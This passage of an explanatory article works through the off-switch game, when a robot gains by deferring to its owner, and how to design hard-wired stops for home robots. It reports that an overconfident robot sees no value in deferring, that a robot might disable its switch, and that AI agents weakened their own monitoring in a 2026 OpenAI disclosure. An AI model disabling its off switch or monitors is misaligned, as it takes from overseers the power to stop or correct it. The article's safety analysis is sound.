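Real owners sometimes decide wrongly. Let q be the probability that the owner makes the wrong choice, whether by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth:

0.7 × (1 − q) × 10 + 0.3 × q × (−20) = 7 − 13q

The robot does better by deferring when 7 − 13q is more than 1, which means q must be below 6/13, or about 46 percent. If the owner is wrong 10 percent of the time, deferring is worth 5.7. If the owner decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 0.5, and the robot does better by ignoring them.

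The robot's confidence matters just as much. If p is its probability that the action is good, with the same payoffs, deferring beats acting when:

q < 2(1 − p) / (2 − p)

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect owner | Deferring wins if the owner's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
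| 100% | 10 | 10 | No such rate |

A robot that is certain its action is good expects no gain from deferring to its owner. It expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − q) from deferring, where q is the chance that the owner wrongly stops it. By this estimate, deferring is never better than acting, and is worse if the owner makes mistakes. The robot reaches the same estimate even when its certainty is mistaken, which is when its owner most needs the off switch. An overconfident robot is therefore dangerous in this model even though it is trying to help.

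The single error rate used here is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

#### What the game leaves out

A robot that defers only to reliable people will sometimes be right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to offer the child a big red off switch. In machinery practice, however, an emergency stop has to work whoever presses it. A home robot could use judgment about a toddler's requests and still have a stop button that anyone can press. This is reasonable only if an unnecessary stop does little harm, which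 is more likely with a robot in a living room than with a car on a motorway.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Such a robot asks about everything, which makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, and a home robot has a great many.

The game also covers a single decision in which the person's answer is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what the person wants another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. The game assumes that the robot aims to benefit the person and knows it may be wrong about how to do so. Omohundro's chess robot has no such aim. The proof identifies a property worth trying to build, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether a trained network has it.

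### Whether a hard-wired stop is enough

Most evidence from working systems is still about software. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had in some cases weakened the systems monitoring them, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Those cases show that a machine can weaken a safeguard in the course of ordinary work if the safeguard is within its reach. A home robot would do much the same thing if it put a wireless stop button away in a drawer while tidying. The cases don't show that robots will resist a stop button or that the agents had a drive to survive, because the agents had no bodies and nobody was trying to switch them off. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that the agents may simply have been too persistent in completing their tasks.

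The obvious remedy is a hard-wired stop, which cuts power to the motors through a circuit that doesn't pass through the planning computer. Once the circuit is open, no plan, goal or misread instruction can keep the motors running, and the robot can't close the circuit again because its arms have no power. This is enough to ensure that the fenced welding arm stops. During repairs, lockout does the same by keeping the power off while the mechanic holds the key.

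For a robot that moves around a house, the weak point of a stop button is the time it takes someone to reach it. The robot might be in another room or have left a laundry basket in front of the button. A designer can put a button on the robot's body and also give the owner a remote control whose signal keeps the robot running, so the robot stops if the signal is lost. The same idea underlies the European Union's rule that autonomous mobile machinery must not operate while its supervisory function is inactive.

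Somebody also has to notice the danger in time to stop the machine. In Tempe, the employee behind the wheel looked back at the road about a second before the crash. In San Francisco, remote staff were watching within seconds, but that was too late. A hard-wired stop doesn't help an owner who is asleep, so the robot also needs safety functions that act without a person, such as a monitor that limits the arm's speed.

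These functions work best when they are simple. Amir Sharif, who founded a company that sells robot safety software, argues in *Rethinking robotic safety* (2026) for a predictable safety layer that keeps working when the AI's perception fails. By contrast, Nvidia's new safety system for humanoids interprets sensor data to decide when to stop, and one of the company's directors said that a robot's "safety brain" and its "functional brain" need to communicate often, according to Mint. More information could prevent needless stops, but the more the safety layer relies on the AI's interpretation of the scene, the more likely it is to repeat the AI's mistakes.

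This trade-off is hard to avoid with a walking robot. If a hard-wired switch cuts its power at once, the robot falls. If the robot lowers itself first, the stop depends on balance software, and engineers must show that this software works even when something else has failed. A home robot with a low, heavy wheeled base can keep the simple switch.

The designer still has to decide what the gripper does when the power goes off. If it opens, the robot drops the pan of hot oil. If it stays shut, it holds the pan but could also trap a child's wrist, so it needs a release that a frightened parent can find and work by hand.
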